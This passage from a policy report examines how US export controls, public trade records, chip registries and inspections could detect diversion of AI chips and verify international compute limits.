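| Shipment record | Yes | Yes, if the buyer has passed goods on before | Yes | As support, mainly for diversion |
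| National trade totals | Yes, for whole countries | Only for rules covering a whole country | Yes, for national figures | No |
| Hiring notice | Yes | Rarely | Only if it contradicts the declared work | No |
| Building permit | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, for a site's size and power | As support |

### From a finding to a penalty

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs American controls on dual-use exports, and its rules make public records relevant to a company's legal position. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with their chips unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert them. But they must ask questions if they see a warning sign in a transaction, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. A reseller's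 name on a Chinese military award notice would presumably be such a sign, since an exporter could find it with a search.

BIS can also put a buyer on the Entity List based only on a significant risk of diversion. A criminal conviction requires proof of what particular people did and knew, which trade records rarely provide. The Supermicro prosecution, for example, relies heavily on private messages and camera footage.

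Megaspeed is the best-documented case in which customs findings preceded penalties. Newspapers published its import figures in October 2025, and BIS listed the company thirteen months later, though officials had opened their own inquiry before the figures appeared. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls a BIS rule of November 2026 the first policy response to the resulting scandal. Because of diversion risks, the rule introduced licence requirements for five countries, including Singapore, where Megaspeed is based, and Malaysia and Indonesia, where its chips arrived. This sequence doesn't prove that the newspapers' analysis changed the policy. House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the investigation, which may show what prompted each step, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed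 Case* (2026).

### American rules in December 2026

The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Until January 2026, its default was to refuse applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case decisions for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, subject to several conditions.

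- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.
- The Chinese customer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.
- The exporter must list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with parent companies there.

The volume limit is generous, since up to 500,000 H200s could go to China if American customers had received a million. Their combined computing power would not be far below Epoch AI's estimate of the total smuggled there by the end of 2025. Faster chips still face a presumption of refusal, as do H200s re-exported from a third country.

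The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminds exporters that sales of these items to a buyer with a Chinese parent need a licence, wherever the buyer is, under a rule in place since November 2023. Exporters therefore have to know who owns their customers, so the closure of Chinese ownership databases makes both compliance and research harder.

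The rule on data centres that rent computing power to companies from China and certain other countries took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply such companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the trillions of operations it performs a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the threshold is about 760 H100s. By the formula given earlier, 760 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days.

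A Chinese company can therefore rent just under 760 H100s' worth of computing power from one data centre without triggering this requirement. It could do the same at a second, since separate sites are counted together only if operators have linked them to work as one. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January, so the threshold may change.

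Congress is also considering whether to require location checks for exported chips. A House committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and negotiators may add it to the annual defence bill. The Act would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Acceptable mechanisms include periodic inspections and location signals. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move chips before a periodic inspection. That worry is sensible, given the dummy servers in the Supermicro case.

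The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that its representatives told Representative Bill Foster the company could track its chips. They never put this in writing, and Foster is a sponsor of the bill.

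One tracking method measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server (300,000 km a second × 0.001 seconds each way). A chip in Shanghai couldn't pass this test for a server in Singapore. However, someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place, and an unpowered chip in a warehouse can't answer at all.

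### How much the treaty proposals rely on public records

None of the five main verification proposals treats public records as its central evidence. Wasil and colleagues give trade data the most prominence, listing customs analysis and financial intelligence among five methods that a government can use without the suspected country's permission. But their precedents depend on information that governments hold. In the American Blue Lantern programme, officials check buyers of military equipment before granting a licence and again after shipment. Banks report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury, and one report led to the discovery of a bribery scheme and the seizure of over $100 million.

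The four later proposals rely more on cooperation. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between them, sensors that measure their power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They treat supplier information, satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. Supplier information could help because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. Open sources might reveal a forbidden AI system through its economic or military effects, but perhaps only after the system had done harm.

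Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think a state can independently learn the "broad shape" of another state's investment in computing and power, but needs that state's help to learn what the computers are doing. They propose installing special verification hardware in data centres and building a shared data centre that both sides trust, which they expect to take several years of serious work.

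*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through the supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". States would report their chips, inspectors would count them, and cameras would help ensure that none were removed. Scher and colleagues combine the widest range of methods for locating existing chips: supply-chain tracking, compulsory reports, intelligence, open sources, power monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

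Koopmanschap and Barten compare these five proposals with three others. Seven of the eight include a register of chip locations, but only two include detecting illegal chip trade and only two include financial intelligence. Researchers who design agreements evidently prefer creating new records to searching existing ones. That makes sense for a treaty, since its members can demand information, but it doesn't help before a treaty exists or with a country that refuses to join.

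### Limits too small to check from outside

Several proposals set limits well below the size of site that outsiders can find. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits from two 2025 proposals, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and others and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, in operations per second. The table converts these limits to numbers of H100s, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, and compares them with the sizes of site that satellites can find.

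| Proposal | Limit | H100s | Can outsiders find a site of this size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring above this size | 16 | No |
| Miotti | Licence above 10¹⁷ operations a second | 100 | No |
| Aguirre | Licence above 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | Usually not |
| Miotti | Ban above 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | Mostly, unless someone hides it |
| Aguirre | Ban above 10²⁰ | 100,000 | Yes, and hiding it would be difficult |

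Outsiders could therefore use these records to help enforce the two bans, but enforcing the three lower limits would depend on declarations, inspections or informants. Public records stop being enough somewhere below 10,000 H100s.

Limits on the total size of a training run have the same problem. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s, which could pass for a hotel, would take 12 days to reach the 10²⁴ operations at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. It would take about four months to reach 10²⁵, the limit in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), and 32 years to reach 10²⁷, where Miotti and Aguirre would ban training. A small hidden site would struggle to exceed the highest limit, but that limit is 250 times the computing that DeepSeek-R1 needed. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous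 system.

Their draft has a smaller gap. It requires approval for training runs above 10²² operations, but an owner could keep sixteen H100s without monitoring and perform that many operations in about a week. Developers may also learn to train one model efficiently across many small sites, and Harack and colleagues assume they will. Ten sites that each look like a hotel would then be as useful for training as one site that satellites could find.

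Tracking new chips avoids much of this difficulty because it covers every chip, however few its owner keeps in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten think an agreement could do this reliably, since so few companies make the chips and their memory. Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of the 4.5 million that Epoch AI could not assign to a named company, leaving perhaps a million untraced, which would still be enough for a thousand sites of 1,000 chips each.

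### Making the records more useful

A chip registry would fill the largest gap. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose registering every powerful AI chip when it leaves the factory. The registry would record each chip's owner, location, transfers and declared purpose, and could connect national customs databases with chip sellers and cloud companies. Every resale would have to be reported. A list of where each country keeps its chips would also be useful to spies and saboteurs, so governments might agree to it only if inspectors could check individual entries without seeing the whole list.

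If owners declared how many chips they have, inspectors could compare the number with trade data. The United States already makes some approved foreign data centres keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Its ordinary record-keeping rules don't cover inventories, so BIS may know how many chips a company has received over the years but not how many it still has. Extending the reports would take up staff time at data centres. A dishonest owner would leave chips out, but inspectors might detect the false statement using customs records.

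Separate HS codes for AI chips and servers would be the cheapest reform. The international six-digit codes change only about every five years, but a country can add its own digits sooner. Anyone could then compare one country's exports of AI servers with another's imports. A smuggler could still declare AI chips or servers as "computer parts", and confidentiality rules might hide the figures in a country with only one large importer.

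Cloud companies can check customers in ways that customs officers can't. Avellar and Grunewald rate identity checks and audits of how much computing each customer receives as moderately effective. They give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. A company that sells medical software can train almost any model, so its line of business is weak evidence of what it is training. Closer checks would reveal more about the purpose but would expose customers' research to a cloud company that may compete with them.

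Reports from suppliers of cooling equipment, transformers and network switches would add a source of information that the chip buyer doesn't control. But suppliers would have to reveal their customers, and most of the equipment would go to ordinary buildings. Limiting the rule to orders above 10 megawatts would reduce the burden, but the reports would then mainly identify sites already visible in satellite images.

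A right to inspect would do the most to confirm or dispel a suspicion. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If 5% of a company's chips were missing, an inspector who asked to see 60 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 0.5% were missing, the chance would be 26%. The inspector would also have to switch the chips on, because a dummy can have a convincing serial number.

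Inspections are expensive. The US administration has requested $450 million for BIS in 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would fully close the agency's resource gap. They suggest using accredited private auditors. The Supermicro indictment refers to a "friendly" auditor, which suggests that BIS, not the exporter, should choose the auditors.

Armed forces will object to most of these reforms on grounds of secrecy. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the openness needed to prove compliance may make a state less secure. A military might accept a count of its chips more readily than an inspection of what they are running, but the count wouldn't reveal whether the military was planning cyberattacks. China could also respond to wider use of its tenders by publishing fewer of them.

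A rule that adds little paperwork can still have large effects on trade. BIS expected its January rule to bring 100 more licence applications and about 28 hours of extra paperwork a year. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that the remote-access rule led companies to delay or cancel $12.58 billion of cloud business within about two weeks. Some of that business may have been what the rule was meant to stop.

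Ordinary laboratories would bear much of the burden of a low threshold. If inspectors wrongly suspected 1% of the sites they examined each year, they would make 10 mistakes among 1,000 large sites and 200 among the 20,000 smaller ones that a low threshold might add. Many of the smaller sites would belong to universities and hospitals, which would need a way to respond privately to suspicions before anyone published their names. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any penalty. The limit would protect small laboratories but leave small secret ones unchecked.

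### Warning time

Building permits usually give the longest warning, although they cover only large sites. Khazna broke ground at Ajman in October 2024 and expected to open the first phase 26 months later, in December 2026. A tender comes before the purchase, but many PLA requests had deadlines of only three to six months. Public shipment records appear later still, and analysts need time to find the relevant ones. C4ADS published its count of university purchases in September 2026, eight to fourteen months after the purchases.

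AI can change a great deal before a purchase appears in a published count. Anthropic published a post on cryptographic weaknesses in July, and about four months later, in December, it issued a statement with OpenAI about more serious ones. C4ADS took longer than that to publish even the most recent purchases in its count.

A permit can be an accurate warning of a building but a misleading guide to its capabilities, because the computing needed for a given level of capability falls over time. At the rate Barnett cites, threefold a year, it would fall almost elevenfold over Khazna's 26 months, though perhaps less for small projects. A treaty limit on computing would go out of date at the same rate, so one that took two years to negotiate would have to be nine times lower to cover the same systems.

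Officials could act sooner with records they already receive. American exporters must file shipment details electronically before the goods leave, and BIS and customs officers can read these filings, but the public can't. Software could compare each filing with Chinese award notices and known resellers the same day, while there is still time to stop the goods. This would work only for chips that leave from the United States. For servers shipped straight from an Asian factory to the buyer, Washington would need the same information from the government of the country where they are built.
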